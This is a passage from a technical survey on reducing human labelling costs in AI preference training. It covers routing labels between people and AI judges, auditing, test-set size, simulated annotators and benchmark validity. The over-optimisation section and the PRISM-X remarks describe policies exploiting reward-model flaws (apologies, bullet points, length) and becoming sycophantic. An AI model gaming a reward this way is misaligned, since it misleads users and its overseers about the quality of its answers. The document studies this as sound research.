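These experiments show that human labels were valuable, but not that people labelled the right comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not test their way of choosing comparisons for people against random selection, or vary the number of human labels. Their budget advice also needs care, because one example exceeds its own budget. It spends all \$50,000 on 50,000 human labels and 500,000 AI labels, then adds automatic filtering of several million comparisons at \$0.01 each.

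### RLTHF

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a more conventional rule, where people label the comparisons for which a reward model's scores give little or no support to the AI's label. GPT-4o first labels every comparison, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The method then sorts the comparisons by how much higher the reward model scores GPT-4o's chosen response than the other one.

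The sorted score differences form a curve with a bend near each end. Above the upper bend, the reward model's scores strongly support the AI's label, and the method keeps it. Below the lower bend, the label is suspect. The method reverses a label without human review if its score difference is below the negative of the value at the upper bend. For example, if the upper bend is at $+2$, the method reverses every label with a difference below $-2$, and people start labelling at $-2$ and work upwards.

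The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on AI labels from well above the lower bend. The repetition keeps the human labels influential even though the AI labels are far more numerous. The cycle then repeats with a new curve. To save more human labels, the researchers ran the cycle on a random quarter of the dataset and used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

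They tested the method on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 training comparisons, and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries with 93,000. The budget for human labels was 6% of the first dataset (about 9,700 labels) and 7% of the second (about 6,500). At \$0.50 a label, the human labels for HH-RLHF would cost about \$4,800, compared with \$80,500 for the full set. They then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO.

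| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did slightly better than full human labelling, with about a fifteenth of the labels. The researchers took these labels from the existing dataset instead of having people label anything new. Before the experiment, they had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

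The simulated annotators therefore always agreed with a reward model, which makes their labels unusually easy for another reward model to learn. On HH-RLHF, the original annotators matched these labels only 75% of the time. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o was 74.7% accurate before any human labelling, so by this standard the AI was about as accurate as the people who made the dataset. If real annotators were right 75% of the time and their mistakes were random, each label would carry a quarter as much signal as a simulated one, and the budget might have to rise from 6% to about 24%.

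Xu and colleagues argue that the changes corrected more labels than they spoiled. DPO had a win rate of 55.7% with the changed labels and 51.0% with the original HH-RLHF labels. The researchers also expect annotators to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer comparisons to judge. Both points are reasonable, but only a test with new human labels can show how much of the saving would remain.

It is also unclear how much the routing rule contributed. When the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor dropped doubtful AI labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels and 87.7% with the full method. The random baseline mixed human and AI labels without either step, so the fairest test of the routing rule would add both steps to that baseline. Another useful baseline would be a reward model trained on the 9,700 human labels alone.

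### CoAct

*CoAct* describes a method for problems with a definite answer, which divides comparisons between people and AI according to how consistent the model's answers are. The model being trained writes eight solutions to each problem. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the preferred response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected one. The method treats this AI label as reliable if at least four or five of the eight solutions agree, depending on the dataset.

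In each of four rounds, 300 comparisons go to an outside judge. Half are the comparisons on which the model's eight answers agree least. The other half look reliable, but the judge checks them because the model can give the same wrong answer eight times. For this half, the method picks the problems whose hidden features are farthest from those of problems the model has already solved correctly. The remaining reliable-looking comparisons keep their AI labels, and the model also writes new problems similar to those it has solved.

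The baselines also used 300 human labels per round, but no AI labels. The table shows final accuracy for Llama 3 8B on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics (WebInstruct).

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Best active-learning baseline | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| CoAct, purchased labels only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
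| CoAct, full method | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

The full method did best on every task, but its selection rule alone did worse than the best baseline. The advantage came from adding AI labels and new problems. With Qwen3-4B, the full method beat the best baseline by 0.3, 4.8 and 1.5 points. Across both models, its lead ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 points, smaller than the 4 to 8 points claimed in the paper's introduction. The physics test has only 156 questions, so a 1.1-point lead there amounts to less than two questions.

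The outside judge was GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, so this experiment did not use human labels either. A program could have checked most of the answers. The rule also has no obvious equivalent for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, where there is no final answer to count.

The paper proves a guarantee on the policy, using the same $(2q-1)^2$ rule to value AI labels. For example, 300 correct labels and 700 AI labels that are 80% accurate count as $300+700\times0.36=552$ correct labels. However, the proof assumes that errors are random, and half of the labelling budget goes to looking for systematic ones.

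### Confident errors

A routing rule fails when the AI is confident and wrong. Suppose an AI judge strongly prefers answers with bullet points. It will give the same verdict every time, so a consistency check won't catch the error. A reward model trained on the judge's labels will learn the same preference and agree with them. The comparison never reaches a person, and the policy learns to write bullet points.

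One way to find AI labels that are confident but wrong is to search for unfamiliar problems, as CoAct does. In the last round with Llama, 83% to 87% of the confident labels selected this way were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when the least consistent of the confident labels were chosen. Searching unfamiliar problems helps find mistakes in mathematics, but it is less useful for finding biases such as a preference for bullet points, which affects familiar prompts just as much.

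Trusting the AI's stated confidence is also risky. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) tested a simple rule that sent a text to experts if GPT-4o stated an uncertainty of 10% or more in its label. The test used news and other texts, and the goal was a finished dataset with at most 5% wrong labels.

| Task | AI only: errors | 10% cut-off: expert labels saved | 10% cut-off: errors | Calibrated cut-off: expert labels saved | Calibrated cut-off: errors |
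|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias | 37.7% | 17.8% | 3.0% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Global warming | 24.8% | 62.5% | 10.1% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 50.4% | 7.1% | 18.1% | 3.8% |

The fixed cut-off missed the target on two of the three tasks. Candès and colleagues propose the calibrated cut-off. Experts first label a random sample. For each possible cut-off, the team uses the sample to calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of the dataset that the AI would mislabel. It then picks the highest cut-off that keeps this bound at or below 5%. The guarantee holds even if the AI's confidence is meaningless, but experts then have to label nearly everything.

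With this guarantee, the AI replaced 14% to 28% of the expert labels, compared with 93% or 94% in RLTHF, though the tasks and targets differ. Newer models would probably replace more. For political bias, routing each article to either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the share replaced from 14% to 42%.

The 5% limit applies to the whole dataset, including the expert labels. On political bias, the AI supplied about 14% of the labels, so an overall error rate of 4.1% means about 30% of the AI's labels were wrong. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the error rate among the AI labels that the team accepts.

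Their method compares each new AI label with known mistakes. People label a random calibration set, and the team picks out the labels the AI got wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong on 2,000 of 10,000 new comparisons, and 15% of the known mistakes meet a certain confidence threshold. About 300 of the 2,000 wrong labels should then meet it too. If 6,000 labels meet it in total, the expected error rate among them is $300/6{,}000=5\%$. The method accepts as many labels as it can without exceeding the chosen error rate. On difficult mathematics problems with a 5% target, its error rate was 4.7%, compared with 11.3% for an alternative method.

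Both guarantees cover only the average over all comparisons, so an AI can meet a 5% error target and still be wrong on nearly every comparison of one rare type.

### Auditing the comparisons nobody checked

The simplest protection is for people to label a small random sample of the comparisons that the routing rule left to the AI. In the example at the start of the section, 300 of the 10,000 unrouted comparisons are wrong, or 3%. A sample of 200 will contain about 6 errors. The exact 95% interval for that result runs from about 1% to 6%, so the team can conclude that between roughly 100 and 600 of the unrouted labels are wrong. Labeling the sample costs \$100 at \$0.50 a label, or \$4,000 with experts at \$20 a label.

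The sample has to be random. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) warns that software for finding likely errors gives a biased estimate of the error rate. The paper also recommends exact confidence intervals, because the usual normal approximation is unreliable when errors are rare. If an audit finds no errors, for example, the normal formula gives an interval of zero width, even though the true error rate could still be nearly 2%.

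If the team only needs to decide whether a batch is good enough, it can use *acceptance sampling*, a method from factory inspection. For example, it could check 200 labels and accept the batch if at most seven are wrong. This rule accepts a batch with 2% errors about 95% of the time and rejects one with 6% errors about 92% of the time. The team can often check fewer labels by starting with a smaller sample and continuing only if the result is unclear. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with the same statistical guarantees.

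When people audit preference labels, their own mistakes are a bigger problem than the sample size. If an ordinary annotator picks the better response 84% of the time, they will dispute about 32 of 200 perfect labels, so they couldn't reliably detect a 3% error rate. The same problem affects the Skywork check, in which people disagreed with 14% of the labels the filter had kept. Some of those labels were probably for close comparisons and weren't errors. An audit therefore needs careful annotators with enough time, and a second person to settle disagreements. It works best for finding clear mistakes, such as a preference for a factually wrong answer.

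The team should also look at which comparisons are wrong. Suppose all 300 errors are among 500 questions about drug doses, where the AI chooses fluent answers over correct ones. The audit of 200 will include about ten of these questions, and the AI will have judged about six of them wrongly. A 60% error rate on drug doses is dangerous, even if the overall rate of 3% seems acceptable. The team can send all 500 questions to experts for \$10,000, then audit a new random sample of the remaining comparisons.

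## Testing whether a method has saved labels

To find out whether a method was worth using, a team has to compare it with the simplest alternative, which is to label randomly chosen comparisons and fit an ordinary reward model. Both methods get the same budget, and people judge the results on a random sample of new requests. An audit of the labels is not enough, because it only shows whether they are right.

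### Counting the whole cost

The methods being compared should have the same total cost, not the same number of labels. Suppose 64 annotators earn \$10 an hour and take three minutes per label, so a label costs \$0.50. With random selection, the team buys 10,000 labels for \$5,000. An active method reaches the same quality with 7,000 labels, which cost \$3,500, and 100 GPU-hours, which cost \$300. If the model updates after every 64 labels and each update takes five minutes, the team also pays the annotators about \$5,800 to wait through 109 pauses. The active method then costs about \$9,600, nearly twice as much as random selection. If updating every 1,000 labels works equally well, the waiting costs \$320 and the total falls to about \$4,100.

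Human labels used outside training also count toward a method's total. Many methods need some to set a penalty, estimate annotators' reliability or give an AI judge examples. These labels are easy to overlook in a simulation, where no person has to supply them. For their offline baseline, Asghari and colleagues saved the policy every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. A run over 200,000 labels produces about 20 versions, so human judges would have to supply about 20,000 labels for this step alone, as many as the best online method needed for training.

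The random baseline needs as much tuning as the new method, with its own penalty, learning rate and stopping point. If the new method also trains on extra prompts or drops doubtful AI labels, the baseline should do the same. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the gain came from the choice of comparisons or from these other differences.

### Reading a saving off two curves

The saving is the ratio of the numbers of labels two methods need to reach the same quality. To measure it, the team trains each method with several numbers of labels, plots accuracy against the number of labels, and finds where each curve reaches the target accuracy. The table gives an invented example.

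| Labels | Random selection | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 66% |
| 2,000 | 64% | 67% |
| 4,000 | 66% | 67.5% |
| 8,000 | 68% | 68% |
| 16,000 | 69% | 68.2% |

To reach 66% accuracy, the new method needs 1,000 labels and random selection needs 4,000, a fourfold saving. To reach 68%, both need 8,000, and only random selection reaches 69%. A method could produce this pattern if it relies on a strong assumption, such as sparsity, that helps when labels are scarce but is not quite true. The saving can also grow as the target accuracy rises, and the 1,000-fold saving that Asghari and colleagues project depends on the gap between the curves continuing to widen.

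Accuracy rises slowly with more labels, so a small error in measuring accuracy causes a large error in the estimated saving. Suppose doubling the labels adds one point of accuracy, as in the formula that Bai, Jones and colleagues fitted, and the new method leads random selection by one point. The new method then needs half as many labels. But if the team measured that lead on 1,000 test pairs, and the two reward models choose different responses on 10% of them, the lead's standard error is also about one point. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 3 points, so the new method might need anywhere from an eighth as many labels as random selection to twice as many.

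### The size of the test set

If two reward models choose different responses on a share $s$ of pairs, and one is more accurate by $\delta$, the number of test pairs needed is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,s}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $s=0.10$ and a gain of one percentage point, the better model is right and the worse model wrong on 5.5% of pairs, while the reverse is true on 4.5%. Detecting this difference takes about 7,850 pairs.

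| Gain in accuracy | Test pairs | Cost at \$0.50 | Cost at \$20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | \$3,925 | \$157,000 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | \$980 | \$39,200 |
| 3 points | 870 | \$435 | \$17,400 |
| 5 points | 310 | \$155 | \$6,200 |

These figures assume that both models score the same pairs. With separate test sets, detecting a one-point gain between two models that are about 70% accurate would take roughly 33,000 pairs per model.

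Proving a small gain can therefore cost more than the gain is worth. If a one-point gain is equivalent to doubling the labels, a method that achieves it spares a team with 5,000 labels from buying another 5,000 for \$2,500, which is less than the \$3,925 cost of the test. For a team with 80,000 labels, the same gain is worth \$40,000, so the test is worth paying for.

The team can compare two reward models more cheaply by running both on unlabelled pairs and buying labels only for the pairs on which they choose different responses. When both choose the same response, they are both right or both wrong, so a label on that pair cannot change the difference in their accuracy. With 7,850 pairs, the models differ on about 785, and labelling those costs about \$390 at \$0.50 a label, or \$15,700 with experts. This measures the difference in accuracy but not the accuracy of either model, and comparing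 a third model would require more labels.

Accuracy varies between training runs because a new random seed changes the order of the labels and often the choice of comparisons. A larger test set does not remove this variation. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, detecting a one-point difference between two methods takes about 16 runs of each, even with a perfect test set. With three runs of each, the difference has to be at least 2.3 points to be detected. The team should also report every run, because an average can hide a collapse like those in the online DPO experiments.

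Repeated runs are expensive with real annotators. If the pool of comparisons is fixed, the team can label all of it once and replay the selection with many seeds. An online method generates new responses in every run, so each run needs new labels. This is largely why studies of online methods simulate their annotators.

### How disagreement hides a gain

Suppose a test label picks the better response with probability $q$, and a reward model picks it on a share $a$ of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, the measured accuracy is

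$$qa+(1-q)(1-a).$$

If a fraction $q$ of the test labels are correct, a perfect reward model has a measured accuracy of $q$, and any improvement appears $2q-1$ times its true size. At $q=0.84$, one possible value for InstructGPT's annotators, a true gain of one percentage point appears as 0.68 points, and detecting it takes about 17,000 pairs instead of the 7,850 needed with error-free labels.

Aouad and colleagues used noisier labels, drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them favored the response that their 70-billion-parameter annotator scored lower. Even that annotator's own scores would match only 66.4% of such labels. A true gain of one point would appear as a third of a point, and the test would need about 73,000 pairs.

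Collecting three votes on each pair makes the test labels more accurate, but comparing two models then takes more labels in total. At $q=0.84$, the number of pairs needed falls from 17,000 to about 10,500, while the number of labels rises from 17,000 to about 31,600. Repeated votes are more useful for measuring how close a reward model is to the ceiling.

People are not fully consistent in their own preferences. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models side by side, then ranked and rated them. The model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials. This gives a rough limit on how well any method could predict a person's favourite.

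### What simulated annotators can show

A simulated annotator can label 200,000 comparisons for only the price of the computation, and researchers can repeat the experiment with as many random seeds as they like. They also know the true reward, so they can measure errors directly. If a method fails on simulated labels that satisfy the method's assumptions, it probably won't work on labels from people.

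Success in simulation is weaker evidence, because a simulator usually has one fixed reward function and makes exactly the kind of random mistakes that the reward model assumes, while people get tired, misread answers and want different things. Asghari and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing a simulator much larger than the model they trained, so that its choices would be too complex for that model to copy easily. But a separate judge would have made the test more convincing, because the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so a policy could score well by learning the simulator's quirks.

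Kirk and colleagues tested simulators by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. When GPT-4o read the participants' own conversations, its estimates of the four models' overall strength correlated at 0.99 with the human estimates, but it put the top two models in the wrong order. When it held its own conversations, the correlation was 0.98 and the order was right. It was much worse at predicting individual favourites, getting 40% right in the first setting and 32% in the second, compared with 25% for guessing. The position of a model on the screen also affected the simulator's choices far more than people's.

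A simulator like this can distinguish a good method from a bad one, but it can't reliably distinguish between two good methods. For example, one of the top two models in *PRISM-X* was trained on everyone's pooled preferences, and the other also adapted to each person. People chose the personalised model's first answer in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%, and after full conversations the two did not differ significantly in how often they came first. Most of the benefit therefore came from the pooled labels, and a simulator could easily have missed or exaggerated what personalisation added.

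*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) tested algorithms that infer people's preferences from their edits, and found no benefit for real participants. The LLM-simulated users exaggerated their edits, which made their preferences easier to infer.

Researchers often check a simulator against people, but the checks tend to be small. In *PanicToCalm* (2025), which describes a counselling model for panic attacks, GPT-4o's preferences matched the majority vote of three experts on 44 of 50 pairs (88%), though the experts agreed with one another only moderately. The 95% interval runs from about 76% to 95%, and a check on 500 pairs would narrow it to about three points either way. For active learning, the check should include pairs that the selection rule picks, because a simulator can match people on ordinary pairs and still differ from them on near-ties.

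### Benchmark scores and policy quality

Reward models are easy to test on public benchmarks, but a higher score does not always lead to a better policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must find the one correct response among four. They then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on those tests was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-$N$ selection.

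A reward model's benchmark score was a much weaker guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO using 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of data averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Labels that raise a reward model's score from 50 to 68 might therefore not improve the policy, and a method that reaches 68 with half as many labels might not improve it either.

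Some reward models with top scores produced poor policies when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the score differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not lead to stronger policies, and finds that the spread of a reward model's scores matters too. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, so two reward models that both rank a pair correctly can change the policy by very different amounts. With $\beta=0.1$, a score gap of 0.2 multiplies the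 odds of the better response by 7.4, while a gap of 0.01 multiplies them by only 1.1.

Benchmarks also become less informative as developers compete on them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the score on the original RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve results on newer benchmarks. Of the 20 highest-scoring models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. A team should therefore train a policy with each method and have people compare the policies' answers.

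### Over-optimisation

A policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes, scoring higher and higher while its answers get worse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Such a flaw might barely affect accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but a policy trained against that reward model can end up apologising in every answer.

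Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of human annotators. For best-of-$N$ selection, they described the gain in true reward by

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the responses from the starting policy, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ here measures how quickly the reward model's errors take over. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but Aouad and colleagues note that the 2023 study found no equally clear law for the number of labels.

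The measured difference between two methods depends on the $d$ at which a team compares them. Suppose $\alpha=1$ for two reward models, with $\beta=0.2$ for one and $\beta=0.3$ for the other. At $d=1$, the gains are 0.8 and 0.7. At $d=2.5$, they are 1.25 and 0.63, but the second gain is that low only because the model is well past its peak. If each stops at its own peak, the gains are 1.25 and 0.83. This last comparison is the fairest, provided the team uses separate human labels to choose the stopping points and run the final test.

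The methods being compared must also use models of the same size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that larger reward models lead to higher true reward, and that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimises less than one with 1 billion when trained with methods like DPO. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain. A test that stops after the first round could therefore overstate the value of later rounds.

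Human judges can also reward the wrong things. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters in a model's first answer multiplied the odds that a person would choose it by 1.57. Preference-trained models wrote longer answers and were more sycophantic, and much of their advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. A team should therefore compare answers of similar length and also check the policies on tests with objective answers.

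### Ranking several policies with fewer human labels

A team that tries several methods has several policies to rank. An AI judge can compare them cheaply. The prediction-powered estimate that Chen and colleagues analysed uses a random sample of human labels to correct the judge's bias.

But the sample is often not random, because it makes sense to collect most of the human votes on the policies that are hardest to tell apart. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to this case. Its method, PP-Rank, weights each vote by one over the probability of choosing that pair of models, and uses the data to set how much weight the AI judge gets.

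Weighting the votes is essential. In one test, researchers aimed for intervals that contain the true difference between two models' scores 90% of the time. When most comparisons were between the leading models, for at least one pair of models the intervals from a standard prediction-powered method without the weights never contained the true difference. PP-Rank's intervals contained it at least 88% of the time for every pair.

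In the main experiment, Sargent and colleagues ranked ten language models using 10,000 votes, plus AI judgements on another 30,000 prompts. Focusing the votes on models that might be the best raised the chance of correctly certifying the top model from 38% to 52%, and adding the AI judgements raised it to 74%. In a separate comparison, PP-Rank's scores had a 36% lower squared error than scores from the votes alone. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of votes, matching that precision without the AI judgements would take about 15,600 votes. A reward model simulated all the votes, so the saving with human votes could differ.

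They also report cutting the cost of evaluation by up to 53%, but by running expensive models less often, not by using fewer human votes. The 53% reduction requires a judge that knows the exact probability of each human choice. With a judge of middling quality the reduction was 14%, and with a useless one it was 0.2%. They prove that even a very good judge cannot fully replace people, because individual human choices are partly random. If the share of votes going to a pair of models shrinks towards zero, the pair's win rate can no longer be estimated with the usual precision.

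PP-Rank must also be tested at equal total cost. Saving 5,600 votes is worth \$2,800 at \$0.50 per vote, but the AI judge needs answers from all ten models to all 30,000 extra prompts. If writing and scoring each answer costs one cent, those 300,000 answers cost \$3,000, slightly more than the saving. If expert votes cost \$20 each, the saving is about \$112,000, far more than the \$3,000 for the AI judgements.
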